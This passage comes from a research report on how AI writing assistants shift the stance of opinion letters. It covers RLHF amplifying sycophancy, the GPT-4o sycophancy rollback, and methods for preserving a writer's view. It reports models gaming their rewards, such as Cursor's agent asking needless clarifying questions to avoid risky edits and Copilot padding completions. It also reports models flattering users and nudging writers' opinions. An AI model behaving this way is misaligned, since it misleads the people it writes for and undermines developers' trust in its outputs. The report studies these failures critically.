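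Objectivity is also the wrong goal for a letter that someone else will sign, because it would make the resident's draft neutral. The rules can be interpreted better, since they require the model to consider the intent behind a request as well as its wording. A person who asks for help with an opinion letter presumably wants it to contain their opinion.

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, asks Claude to be even-handed on contested political subjects and not to manipulate people. Anthropic also has Claude use the document to generate some of its training data. OpenAI and Anthropic both present their documents as goals rather than descriptions of how their models behave. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully follow its rules, and Anthropic promises to disclose where Claude falls short, for example in the system cards it publishes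 about its models.

The companies write these rules for themselves, and Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that European Union law is unlikely to fill the gaps. The EU's AI Act treats systems intended to influence voting as high-risk, but that isn't the stated purpose of a tool for improving posts. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess risks to civic discourse, but it is unclear whether a court would count slanted edits as such a risk. The AI Act also requires some organisations to disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Writers in the UK experiment seldom edited their AI paragraphs, so human review is a weak safeguard here.

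To find out whether a model follows a rule against steering, a developer has to test it on the task in question. Many researchers study political bias by asking the model for its own position, for instance with questions from opinion polls. Tsirtsis and colleagues conclude from their results on atheism that such tests are probably not enough to detect bias in editing.

An even-handedness test can also ask for the same kind of help on opposite sides, such as an essay for gun control and another against it, and compare their quality. This comes closer, but a model could write two equally good essays and still soften every draft it edits that opposes gun control. Such a test covers rewriting only if it starts from drafts people have written, like the matched test set described earlier. Developers could add this test to the evaluations in their system cards. They would need to repeat it with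 the prompts used in deployed products, because testing the model without them wouldn't have caught the line in Grok's prompt.

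## What user approval rewards: acceptance, preference and sycophancy

Companies train models on records of which suggestions users accept or ignore, which drafts they choose and when they press thumbs-up buttons. Users may not catch a shift in stance that a developer's tests miss, because they judge a text as a whole and its stance is only one of the things they react to. A mild preference for polish can teach a model to distort opinions even if no user wants that.

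### How a small preference grows in training

Under the reward-model rule from earlier, raters prefer text A to text B with probability σ(rA − rB), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t). Suppose they compare two versions of the resident's letter (the numbers are invented). The distorted version gains 1.0 for polish but loses 0.1 because a few raters notice that the worry about carers is missing, so it scores 0.9. The faithful version is plainer and scores 0.5. Raters therefore choose the distorted letter with probability σ(0.9 − 0.5) = σ(0.4), or about 60%.

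More attentive raters would help. If they always noticed that the distorted letter left out the carers and took off 1.0, it would score 0 and win about 38% of the time. More data from the same raters would only let the reward model estimate the 60% more precisely.

Training then widens the lead. The objective described earlier charges the model for drifting from its starting point, at a price set by β. Its exact solution multiplies the starting probability of each text by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The odds of the distorted letter therefore grow by a factor of e^(0.4/β). For a model that starts by writing each version half the time, the results are:

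| β | Distorted letters after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 73% |
| 0.2 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 98% |

People chose the faithful letter four times in ten, but the model hardly ever writes it when the penalty for departing from the starting model is lowest. Reranking has a similar effect without any training. If half of the letters the software generates are faithful, and it shows the highest-scoring of four, the writer sees a faithful letter only when all four are faithful, which happens one time in 16.

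Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove the general version of this result. Optimisation makes a behaviour more common when it is over-represented among the highest-scoring outputs, and less common when it is under-represented. They also tested publicly available reward models on questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer, scoring 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it for each prompt. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the endorsements scored higher on average. Selecting the highest-scoring reply from a growing number of candidates made a model agree with mistaken users more often on those prompts and less often on the others, where corrections scored higher.

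For opinion letters, the scores probably penalise large errors but reward small ones. Suppose half of a model's letters are faithful, 45% exaggerate mildly and 5% argue for the wrong side. When comparing each type of error with a faithful letter, raters choose the mild exaggeration 60% of the time and the reversal 1% of the time. With β at 1, training cuts reversals from 5% to about 0.04% of letters but raises mild exaggerations from 45% to 57%. A developer who counted only reversals would see a large improvement and miss the increase in exaggeration.

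### What clicks and edits record

A product can collect several signals of approval, and each can be high for reasons unrelated to stance.

| Signal | What else can produce it |
|---|---|
| The writer accepts a suggestion | Haste, or a sentence that is true but beside the writer's point |
| The text is still there later | The writer never reread it, or has come to agree with it |
| The writer prefers one draft | Clearer or more impressive prose |
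| The writer makes few edits | Little time, or a change too subtle to notice |
| The writer gives a thumbs-up | The pleasure of being agreed with |

Published accounts of training on acceptance come mainly from the makers of programming tools. The simplest approach is to train a filter that hides suggestions people are unlikely to take. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) treats accepted suggestions as positive examples and rejected or ignored ones as negative, so a suggestion counts as negative even if the programmer was typing too fast to read it.

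The code editor Cursor trains the completion model itself. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the method with a simplified reward of +0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model should therefore make a suggestion only when the estimated chance of acceptance is at least 25%. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and other factors. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and people accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both percentages are relative, the total number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01).

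The reward for silence would suit opinion writing, where the software often can't know what the writer thinks yet. The reward for acceptance is riskier. Suppose 40% of the charge's supporters would accept "It could also hurt some local shops", because it is true, while 35% would accept a clumsier sentence about the air on Mill Street that is closer to what they meant. The average rewards are 0.15 and 0.10, so training favours the sentence about shops. The people Bhat and colleagues interviewed accepted suggestions for much the same reason as these supporters.

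According to *The road to better completions*, GitHub first optimised its Copilot assistant for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It now also counts the characters that people accept and later keep. That measure also has a weakness, since an early version trained with reinforcement learning produced overlong completions padded with comments, and GitHub had to add a penalty for them.

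Whether users keep an AI's suggestion is a better signal for code than for opinions. A programmer who keeps a faulty line will often discover the mistake when the program fails, and then delete the line. But a newspaper can print a letter that overstates its writer's view, and the writer may never reread it.

In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor trains a coding agent on live use, with measures such as whether its edits persist. They argue that real users are hard to fool, so each of the model's attempts to game the reward becomes something like a bug report. This works only if someone notices the problem. In one case, the model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward included no penalty for code it hadn't written. The team noticed a steep fall in the editing rate and changed the reward.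 A writing assistant could learn similar avoidance, asking questions it doesn't need answered or offering only sentences that nobody would object to.

The deeper problem with rewarding retention is that writers may keep a suggestion because it changed their minds. In the experiments with slanted autocomplete, writers' attitudes shifted toward the slant of the suggestions. If the resident accepts a sentence about shopkeepers, comes to believe it and leaves it in, the log is the same as if the sentence had expressed the resident's view all along. A model trained on retention could therefore learn to persuade, although nobody seems to have tested whether this happens. Waiting longer before checking doesn't help, because a writer who has changed their mind will still keep the sentence. To tell the two cases apart, the developer needs to know what the writer thought beforehand, or to withhold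 suggestions from some writers at random.

Collecting ratings later does help when writers come to regret a text. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found a cluster of about 50 in which people had sent messages that Claude drafted or coached, mostly to partners and relatives. They often regretted it, and some said "It wasn't me." In separate data on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, conversations in which people handed over such personal decisions had above-average approval. Approval was well below average where there were signs that people had acted against their own values. Those signs often included expressions of regret, so the lower approval partly results from how the category was defined. Still, a thumbs-up given before the message is sent can't reflect how the writer will feel afterwards.

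Edits are the most informative signal because they show which words the writer objected to. If the resident changes "we must" back to "I think we should probably", the developer learns that the AI overstated the resident's view. But the writers in the UK experiment left most AI paragraphs alone, and those who do edit are presumably the ones who read most carefully. Training on edits would therefore correct the distortions writers notice and treat the ones they miss as approved.

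### How strongly approval favours agreement

Sycophancy is the best-studied example of approval rewarding the wrong thing. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested which features of a reply predicted that people would choose it over another. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

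Optimising for these preferences had mixed effects. When the researchers used the reward model behind Claude 2 to pick the best of up to 32 replies, two kinds of sycophancy decreased. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, some kinds increased. But sycophancy was already present when that stage began, so human ratings can't be its only source.

A newer study suggests that the preference for agreement is weaker and less consistent than people often assume. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compares chosen and rejected replies in three public datasets, using a language model to score each reply from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation).

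| Collection | Chosen reply more agreeable | Equal | Chosen reply less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid raters) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (volunteer users) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable reply won about 59% of the time in the first two collections and 52% in the third. The advantage was often largest where agreeing was reasonable, such as when the user was right. But on moral and interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid, agreement had an advantage of 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and a disadvantage of 2.3 points in Community Alignment. The pressure to agree therefore depends on who rates the replies and what the developer asks those raters.

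A lead of 59% is still concerning, since 60% was enough in the example of the invented letter. But the agreeable replies may have been better in other ways, so agreement may account for only part of the lead.

A model that replaces human raters can still reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that were likely to make an AI judge favour agreement, then trained a small Llama model with grading instructions that either emphasised or suppressed them. The versions trained with instructions emphasising these values agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often. The effect is modest, and the researchers had chosen values likely to cause it.

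### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In this report's terms, some of this behaviour was amplification in conversation.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's sycophancy to an update that combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. It didn't publish tests that separate the changes, so nobody outside the company can say how much the ratings contributed.

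OpenAI approved the update after its automated tests generally looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, although some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. The release process had no test for sycophancy, and OpenAI later said that going with the users' approval was the wrong decision. A writing assistant that made everyone's letters a little more forceful could pass the same kind of trial, and fewer people would complain afterwards, because an exaggerated letter is much harder to spot than a chatbot that praises everything.

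### Agreement, approval and extreme opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, a 2025 preprint, reports three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. People preferred chatbots that validated their views to chatbots that challenged them. Brief conversations with the validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the challenging ones had the opposite effect. People also saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased, much as writers in the autocomplete experiments mostly missed a slant that matched their own.

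Validation made the conversations enjoyable, while a one-sided selection of facts made attitudes more extreme. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) found a similar pattern on ranked-choice voting, where slanted information had a strong effect on opinions and a sycophantic tone had a smaller one. A developer might be able to keep the warm tone and drop the one-sided content. But a writer who requests an opinion letter has usually asked for one-sided content. The assistant has to argue the writer's case without making the writer more certain of it, and an enjoyment rating can't show whether it has done so.

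The chatbots in the 2025 preprint were instructed to be sycophantic or disagreeable, and ordinary ones may affect people differently. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make decisions on subjects from investing to public policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before choosing. The chatbot had no instruction to flatter, but it gave 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Even so, the conversations brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. The researchers think that even a flattering adviser mentions things people had overlooked.

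A more sycophantic version weakened this moderating effect but didn't reverse it, and people rated that version slightly less useful, by 0.07 points on a five-point scale. Together with the preprint, this suggests that people rate an assistant lower for opposing them but don't much care whether it agrees a little or a lot. If the same is true of letters, approval would discourage an assistant from arguing against the writer but would hardly distinguish a faithful letter from a mildly exaggerated one, and users would choose between those two on polish.

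The moderating effect may not carry over to letters. An adviser can mention the night-shift workers and let the resident decide how much they matter. But if an assistant leaves them out of a letter supporting the charge, nothing in it will remind the resident or the newspaper's readers of them.

### When the assistant is less agreeable

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested the same assistants on sycophancy benchmarks and with people. They gave GPT-5.4-mini four personas: a baseline with no special instructions, an "objective" persona that put accuracy ahead of agreement, and "soft" and "hard" sycophantic personas that validated users to different degrees. One benchmark used opinion questions with two possible answers, so an assistant with no tendency to side with the user would agree 50% of the time. The objective persona agreed 54.8% of the time, the baseline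 71.7% and the hard-sycophantic persona 89.5%. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer on factual questions, the objective persona ended up correct 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6% and the hard-sycophantic persona 8.7%.

In the first study with people, 200 participants each talked with one of the personas about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. They rated the objective persona lowest. After statistical adjustment, its ratings on a five-point scale were lower than the baseline's by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. The baseline's ratings didn't differ significantly from those of the sycophantic personas, which fits the idea that approval levels off once an assistant is fairly agreeable.

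People changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between personas. Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective persona and 3.6% with the baseline, though the overall test for this difference narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple testing. If the difference is real, the objective persona's arguments may have given some people a reason to doubt their view. An assistant that does this might be doing its job well, but users might rate it lower for this.

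The cause of the low ratings is uncertain. Naveed and Fain's instructions changed tone and agreement together, so people may have objected to how the assistant disagreed rather than to the disagreement itself. If so, a more tactful assistant could close much of the ratings gap.

In the second study, the assistant only gave feedback on writing. Each of the 198 participants drafted two emails, one about receiving the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours, then got comments from one of the personas and revised the drafts themselves. On an AI grader's scale of 0 to 5, average scores rose by 0.24 to 0.34 points depending on the persona, and final scores didn't differ detectably between personas. The confidence intervals for differences from the baseline reached at most about 0.2 points, so a large effect on quality is unlikely.

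The objective persona's users wrote emails that were just as good, which is mildly good news for anyone who wants a less flattering writing coach. But the result provides no evidence about whether the assistant preserves a writer's stance, because users were assigned their complaints, the grader scored writing quality rather than fidelity to an opinion, and the assistant couldn't add its own words to the emails.

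### Why a sycophancy score can't certify a ghostwriter

The objective persona's 54.8% agreement rate is close to ideal for an adviser, because the answer hardly depends on who is asking. But if that persona drafted letters the same way, it would put about 45% of its users on the wrong side of the question. The hard-sycophantic persona, which agreed 89.5% of the time, would misrepresent far fewer people. Ghostwriting requires following the writer's view, which is a fault in advice, so a low score on a sycophancy benchmark can't show that a model preserves stance. A high score can't either, because these benchmarks measure whether the answer matches the user's view, not how strongly it states that view. "We must charge drivers now" matches the resident's view as well as "we should probably charge drivers" does.

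Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. A writing assistant might use such a profile to imitate how the user writes, which is helpful, or to guess what the user thinks. A sycophancy test doesn't distinguish between these uses.

The best choice of raters also depends on the task. Shapira and colleagues suspect that reward models become more sycophantic when the people who wrote the prompts also rate the replies, since they may favour replies that share their own mistakes. If they are right, independent raters would help train a better adviser. They would be less suitable for training a ghostwriter, because only the person who asked for the letter knows what it was supposed to say.

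### What a penalty on agreement would do

A developer might try to prevent sycophancy by lowering the reward whenever the model agrees with the user. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest such penalty that stops training from making a model more sycophantic. They apply it only when the user's belief is false, so there is a correct answer for the model to move toward. An opinion about a rush-hour charge has no such answer, so applying the same penalty when the model helps someone write a letter about the charge would do harm.

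Suppose the resident's own position scores 0.7 in favour of the charge. The exaggerated letter still has a reward of 0.9 and the faithful letter 0.5, while a neutral letter has 0.4. The developer now subtracts 0.6 from the reward of any letter that supports the resident's view.

| Letter | Reward | Reward after the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Faithful | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Neutral | 0.4 | 0.4 |

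The neutral letter now scores highest. The faithful letter has dropped to last place and is still 0.4 behind the exaggerated one, because the penalty lowered both scores by the same amount. If the penalty works equally well on both sides, supporters' letters move from 0.7 to 0.5 and opponents' from 0.3 to 0.5. The result is neutralisation, with D at zero and A at −0.20.

The penalty could also cause redirection, because it depends on software that detects agreement. Shapira and colleagues warn that such software will have difficulty distinguishing neutrality from soft endorsement. Suppose it detects support for the charge but misses opposition expressed as concern for shopkeepers. Supporters' letters still fall to 0.5, while opponents' letters stay at 0.3. D and A are both −0.10, so the model now favours opponents of the charge, although nobody gave it a view on the subject.

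Nobody seems to have measured whether real efforts against sycophancy have this side effect. It matters in practice because people use the same model for advice and for letters, and OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawn update, to use training and system prompts to explicitly steer the model away from sycophancy. Subtracting the 0.6 from the exaggerated and neutral letters instead would put the faithful one first, but the developer would need to know that the resident's position was 0.7, which a log of clicks doesn't show.

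## Training and steering models to preserve stance

Writers in the UK opinion-writing experiment stated their views before they saw any AI text, so the experiment collected information that a log of clicks lacks. Röttger and colleagues used readers' ratings from the experiment to build a system that chooses, from several AI paragraphs, one that should look about as extreme as the writer's own. The system roughly halved the exaggeration, but writers liked the results less.

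### Choosing a less exaggerated paragraph

For this test, the researchers recruited 769 new writers between December 2025 and January 2026. Each writer addressed three propositions, one per condition, in random order. The AI models worked only from bullet points, because AI had exaggerated writers' views most with that input in the main experiment. Then 2,543 readers rated the paragraphs, with about five readers for each.

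In the control condition, the researchers gave the models the usual request. In the second condition, they added a 113-word instruction telling the models that AI assistance makes writers seem more extreme and that most writers dislike this, and asking them not to distort the writer's stance.

The third condition used reranking with two reward models, both made by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on ratings from the main experiment. They predict how readers will perceive a writer's stance, not which text people will choose. One takes an AI paragraph and predicts its perceived stance from 0 to 100. The other takes the writer's bullet points and predicts the perceived stance of the paragraph the writer would have written alone.

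The AI model wrote ten candidate paragraphs. The bullet-point model set a target, the paragraph model scored each candidate, and the software calculated

δ = |candidate − 50| − |target − 50|

A positive δ means the candidate looks more extreme than the writer's own paragraph would, and a negative δ means it looks more moderate. The software multiplied the size of δ by 0.688 if δ was positive and by 0.448 otherwise, then showed the writer the candidate with the lowest score. These weights are the shares of writers who objected to each kind of change, and they penalized exaggeration about one and a half times as heavily as understatement of the same size.

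With no intervention, AI assistance raised perceived extremity by 7.4 points. With the added instruction, the rise was 6.2 points, but the difference between the two could be due to chance (p = .08). With reranking, the rise was 3.4 points, about 54% smaller than with no intervention.

The instruction may still have helped a little, since the estimate is a 16% reduction and the test can't rule out a modest effect. The test also used only one prompt, with models from 2025. But the result fits *Voice Under Revision*, where asking models to keep an author's voice reduced the changes without altering their general direction.

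### What the selection formula misses

The formula compares distances from the middle of the scale, so it ignores which side a paragraph takes. Suppose the target for the resident's letter about the rush-hour charge is 66, and the model writes these four candidates.

| Candidate's predicted stance | δ | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 84 | +18 | 12.4 |
| 72 | +6 | 4.1 |
| 58 | −8 | 3.6 |
| 34 | 0 | 0 |

The software would choose the letter at 34, which opposes the charge. This should seldom happen, because the candidates all come from the same bullet points and will usually take the same side. But a writer at 53 could more easily get a paragraph at 47. Using |candidate − target| instead would fix the problem. The four distances would then be 18, 6, 8 and 32, and the software would choose the letter at 72.

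The target is uncertain because, on paragraphs kept out of its training, the bullet-point model was off by 9.28 points on average, more than the 7.4 points of exaggeration it was helping to correct. Predictions from incomplete information also tend toward the average, so the model probably set targets that were too moderate for people with strong views. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from choosing milder paragraphs for everyone. The published averages don't show how close each paragraph came to its writer's position.

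This problem should be smaller for rewriting. If the resident has already written the letter, the software can score it directly instead of guessing from notes.

### The cost in approval

Writers strictly preferred the AI paragraph to their own 58.9% of the time without an intervention and 48.8% with reranking. Reranking also reduced the gains that readers perceived from AI assistance, by 26.9% for clarity and 16.7% for knowledge, although they still found the AI paragraphs clearer than the writers' own.

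The gain in perceived confidence shrank by 27.3%. Röttger and colleagues list this as a side effect because writers had said they didn't mind seeming more confident. But confidence is part of a person's stance, and AI assistance had made readers' impressions of it less accurate. A letter that sounds less certain is better for a resident who is unsure about the charge.

Röttger and colleagues argue that the AI's good and bad effects are hard to separate. Writers who seem extreme also tend to seem confident (a correlation of 0.60), clear (0.52) and knowledgeable (0.28). The more closely an attribute was correlated with extremity, the more reranking reduced the AI's effect on it. The researchers conclude that making AI text less extreme is likely to also make it less appealing, which would leave developers little reason to do it.

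The pattern is real, but one would expect it from selecting on a single score. If clarity and extremity have a correlation of 0.52, paragraphs chosen to be one standard deviation less extreme will be about 0.52 standard deviations less clear on average. But extremity accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in clarity (0.52² ≈ 0.27), and many paragraphs are both moderate and clear.

A better rule could look for paragraphs that are both clear and moderate. Among equally extreme paragraphs, clarity varies with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.52²), or 0.85. The best of three draws from a bell curve is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. Picking the clearest of three equally moderate candidates would gain 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72, which is more than the 0.52 lost. This estimate is optimistic, because ten paragraphs that one model writes from one set of notes are probably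 more alike than paragraphs by different people. Still, it suggests that the selection rule causes part of the measured trade-off.

Some of the trade-off may remain under any rule. Readers who can't tell what a muddled letter supports may rate it near 50, so making the letter clearer will move its rating away from 50 even if its claims stay the same. Writers may also enjoy seeing their view stated more strongly than they would state it.

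The experiment can't separate these explanations, partly because reranking also involved asking a model for several different versions at once, which alone might produce plainer paragraphs. A fourth condition, in which writers saw one of the ten candidates at random, would have shown how much of the ten-point drop in preference came from the selection.

### Edits that a writer can refuse

Reranking still gives the writer a complete new text. Ziegenbein and colleagues instead trained a model to suggest separate edits that the writer can accept or reject one at a time. They built it to make online arguments more appropriate by toning down excessive emotion, removing signs that the author isn't taking the issue seriously and clarifying confused reasoning. Because the system is meant to change tone, it is an imperfect guide to preserving stance, but its training method could serve either goal.

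The model, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, reads an argument and returns a list of passages with a replacement for each. Three automatic checks then examine every edit:

- The similarity check compares embeddings of the sentence before and after the edit. Its cutoff is loose enough to accept about 99% of human edits.
- The fluency check rejects edits that damage the sentence. It learned from corrections that people had made and from the same corrections in reverse. When it accepted an edit in testing, it was right 88% of the time.
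- The pattern check ignores the words and looks only at the sequence of kept, deleted, added and substituted ones. It rejects sequences that are unusual for human editors, such as small changes scattered through a long passage.

A writer should be able to accept one suggestion, reject the next, and still have fluent text, because the fluency check tests each edit on its own.

Half the reward is the share of edits that pass all three checks. For the other half, the software applies only the passing edits and a further classifier scores the appropriateness of the result from 0 to 1. If three of four edits pass and the revised argument scores 0.60, the reward is

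0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.675

If no edit passes, the reward is zero. The researchers then trained the model by group relative policy optimisation, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same request:

1. The model reads an argument and writes eight different sets of edits.
2. The software calculates a reward for each set.
3. It subtracts the average of the eight rewards from each one. If the average is 0.55, the set above gets +0.125.
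4. Training makes the sets with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely, while a small penalty keeps the model near its starting point.

The group average sets the standard for a good answer to each argument, so the method doesn't need a second network to estimate it. Training consisted of two passes over 35,537 arguments.

The researchers tested it on 225 other arguments. In the table, "made appropriate" means that the classifier changed its verdict from inappropriate to appropriate.

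| System | Edits passing all checks | Made appropriate by all edits | Made appropriate by passing edits only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier rewriting system | 23.3% | 55.1% | 29.3% |
| Llama before training | 54.3% | 40.4% | 29.8% |
| Llama trained for appropriateness alone | 31.6% | 89.8% | 32.4% |
| Llama with the full reward | 66.9% | 42.2% | 36.4% |
| GPT-5 with the same prompt | 61.8% | 61.8% | 39.6% |

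Training the model only for appropriateness fixed nearly 90% of the arguments, but mostly through edits that failed at least one check. Training with the full reward produced many more acceptable edits but fixed fewer than half the arguments. GPT-5 came close to the trained model's pass rate without this training.

The researchers also removed one check at a time from the reward. Without the fluency check, the share of edits that passed all three checks fell from 66.9% to 33.3%, and without the similarity check it fell to 51.1%. Without the pattern check, the share rose to 70.9%, although the model made fewer passing edits (996 instead of 1,221). The evidence for including the pattern check is therefore weaker than for the other two.

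These scores come from the same checks that supplied the reward, so human ratings are better evidence. Three native English speakers rated 200 edits from 1 to 5. On similarity to the original, the trained model averaged 4.41, the untrained Llama 4.29 and the earlier rewriting system 3.13. The trained model's only significant gain over the untrained Llama was in fluency, from 4.38 to 4.46. So most of the improvement over the earlier system came from starting with a better model and asking it for separate edits.

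### When small edits add up

A second human test is more worrying for stance preservation. The researchers fed the model's revised arguments back to it for 11 rounds. The share classified as appropriate rose from 42.2% to 66.2%, while their measured similarity to the originals fell from 0.742 to 0.499. Most individual edits still passed the similarity check in the later rounds, but together they moved the arguments away from what their authors had written.

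Raters then compared four versions of each of 100 arguments for overall quality. They ranked the 11-round version first 82% of the time and the one-round version first 9%. A model trained on those choices would learn to keep editing. Developers could at least detect the drift by comparing the finished text with the original draft as well as checking each edit.

All three checks could also miss an edit that reverses a claim. Changing "we should charge drivers" to "we should not charge drivers" adds one word, keeps the sentence grammatical and follows a common human editing pattern. Embedding similarity often misses an added "not", and the reversed sentence is still polite, so the edit could earn the full reward, as could deleting "probably".

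Ziegenbein and colleagues didn't report testing whether edits that reverse a sentence's meaning pass their three checks. One could insert or remove "not" in a few hundred acceptable edits and count how many still pass. A fourth check, such as requiring the old and new sentences to entail each other, would be simple to add.

Strong feeling can also be part of a stance. A resident who calls the air on Mill Street "a disgrace" may not want an assistant to change that to "a concern." The researchers warn that their system could be misused for tone policing. Showing each edit separately lets the resident reject such a change, provided they read each suggestion.

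### Learning from what users change

Another line of research uses people's edits to AI drafts as training data. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024), Gao, Taymanov and colleagues introduced a framework called PRELUDE and a method called CIPHER. When a user edits a draft, CIPHER prompts a language model to describe the preference that would explain the edit. It stores the description with the context and retrieves it when a similar task comes up. One description it learned from edits to summaries was "Concise, conversational, and whimsical bullet-point summaries with emojis."

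GPT-4 simulated the users, each with a hidden list of preferences. Across 200 tasks, CIPHER reduced total editing by about 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with an assistant that learned nothing. The hidden preferences concerned style, such as length, format and tone. The simulated users had no opinions of their own, so the experiment didn't test whether the assistant preserved a writer's stance.

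If the user makes few or no edits, CIPHER keeps its current description of the user's preferences as correct, which would be risky for opinions. The rule is reasonable for bullet points, which a user can see at a glance, but writers in the UK experiment left most AI paragraphs unedited. If CIPHER had guessed that a writer wanted a forceful tone, it would have counted most of those unedited paragraphs as confirmation.

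*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to training the model itself. It describes three ways a model can learn from an edited draft: by imitating the edited text, by learning to prefer it to the original draft, or by learning to reduce the amount of editing.

Their theory assumes that edits tend to move a text toward what the user wants, and that from any draft there is at least some probability, γ, of the user producing the ideal text. Under these assumptions, editing shrinks the gap between the model's output and the ideal:

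gap after editing ≤ (1 − γ) × gap before editing

If γ is 0.5, editing removes at least half the gap. If writers fully correct an exaggerated letter only 5% of the time, the formula guarantees only a 5% reduction. A model trained to imitate the edited letters could then learn nearly all of the exaggeration.

Misra and colleagues tested something similar with simulated "weak" users, who each time corrected only some of the ways a draft departed from their preferences. For summaries, training a model to imitate the edited texts reduced later editing from 0.95 to 0.54 of the draft's length when the edits came from thorough users, but only to 0.93 when they came from weak ones. Combining imitation with learned preferences reduced it to 0.21 with thorough users' edits and 0.36 with weak users' edits.

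The recovery is encouraging, but the weak users chose at random which preferences to correct, so over thousands of drafts each preference received plenty of corrections. Writers who don't notice a missing "probably" may miss it every time, in which case more data from them won't restore it.

Real people also leave much of the model's style in place when they edit its drafts. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues asked 81 people to edit AI drafts of personal texts, such as wedding vows or an apology, until they sounded like themselves. Editing moved the drafts closer to each person's own writing on a measure of style similarity, but the results still resembled AI writing more than they resembled that person's unaided work. Participants nonetheless felt that the edited texts represented their style as well as their unaided writing did. The study measured only style,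 and people might find a change of opinion easier or harder to notice.

### Learning from what users write alone

Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, criticise PRELUDE because editing a draft influences what the user writes. In their alternative, PLUME, the user and the assistant do each task separately, without the user seeing the assistant's draft, and the assistant learns by comparing the two texts.

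The PROSE method writes a description of the user's preferences, generates a text from it, compares that text with the user's own and revises the description, up to five times. It then discards preferences that the user's earlier samples don't support. On a scale where 0 is an assistant given no information about the user and 100 is one given the user's true preferences, PROSE scored 33 points higher than CIPHER. Putting the user's samples in the prompt worked better than PROSE on average, and combining the two worked best. GPT-4o again simulated the user in the main tests.

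A stance baseline needs the same independence, but old writing samples can't supply the stance. Earlier letters might show that the resident writes short sentences and makes dry jokes. But even if one of those letters opposed higher parking fees, the assistant could only guess that the resident also opposes the rush-hour charge.

Style descriptions can carry an opinion too. PLUME's preferences for reviews of research papers include "be sharply critical". If an assistant applied this to a review of a paper the reviewer had liked, it would change the verdict while matching the reviewer's style by its own measure. A writing profile could safely include sentence length, favourite words and punctuation, but the assistant should use the current draft or notes to decide how much praise, blame and certainty to express.

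### Keeping the author's perspective in a summary

Researchers working on news summarisation have also tried to preserve the political opinions in a text. In *P^3SUM* (2023), Liu, Feng and colleagues classified articles and their summaries as left, centre or right, and found that existing systems' summaries had a different label from the article in more than half of cases. The human-written summaries in two standard datasets differed from their articles about as often, so a model trained on them would learn to change the label too.

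Their system uses a diffusion language model, which starts with random noise and refines the whole summary over 1,000 steps. At each step, a classifier estimates the political leaning of the current version, and the software nudges the text toward the article's leaning. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so a classifier could judge only the part written so far.

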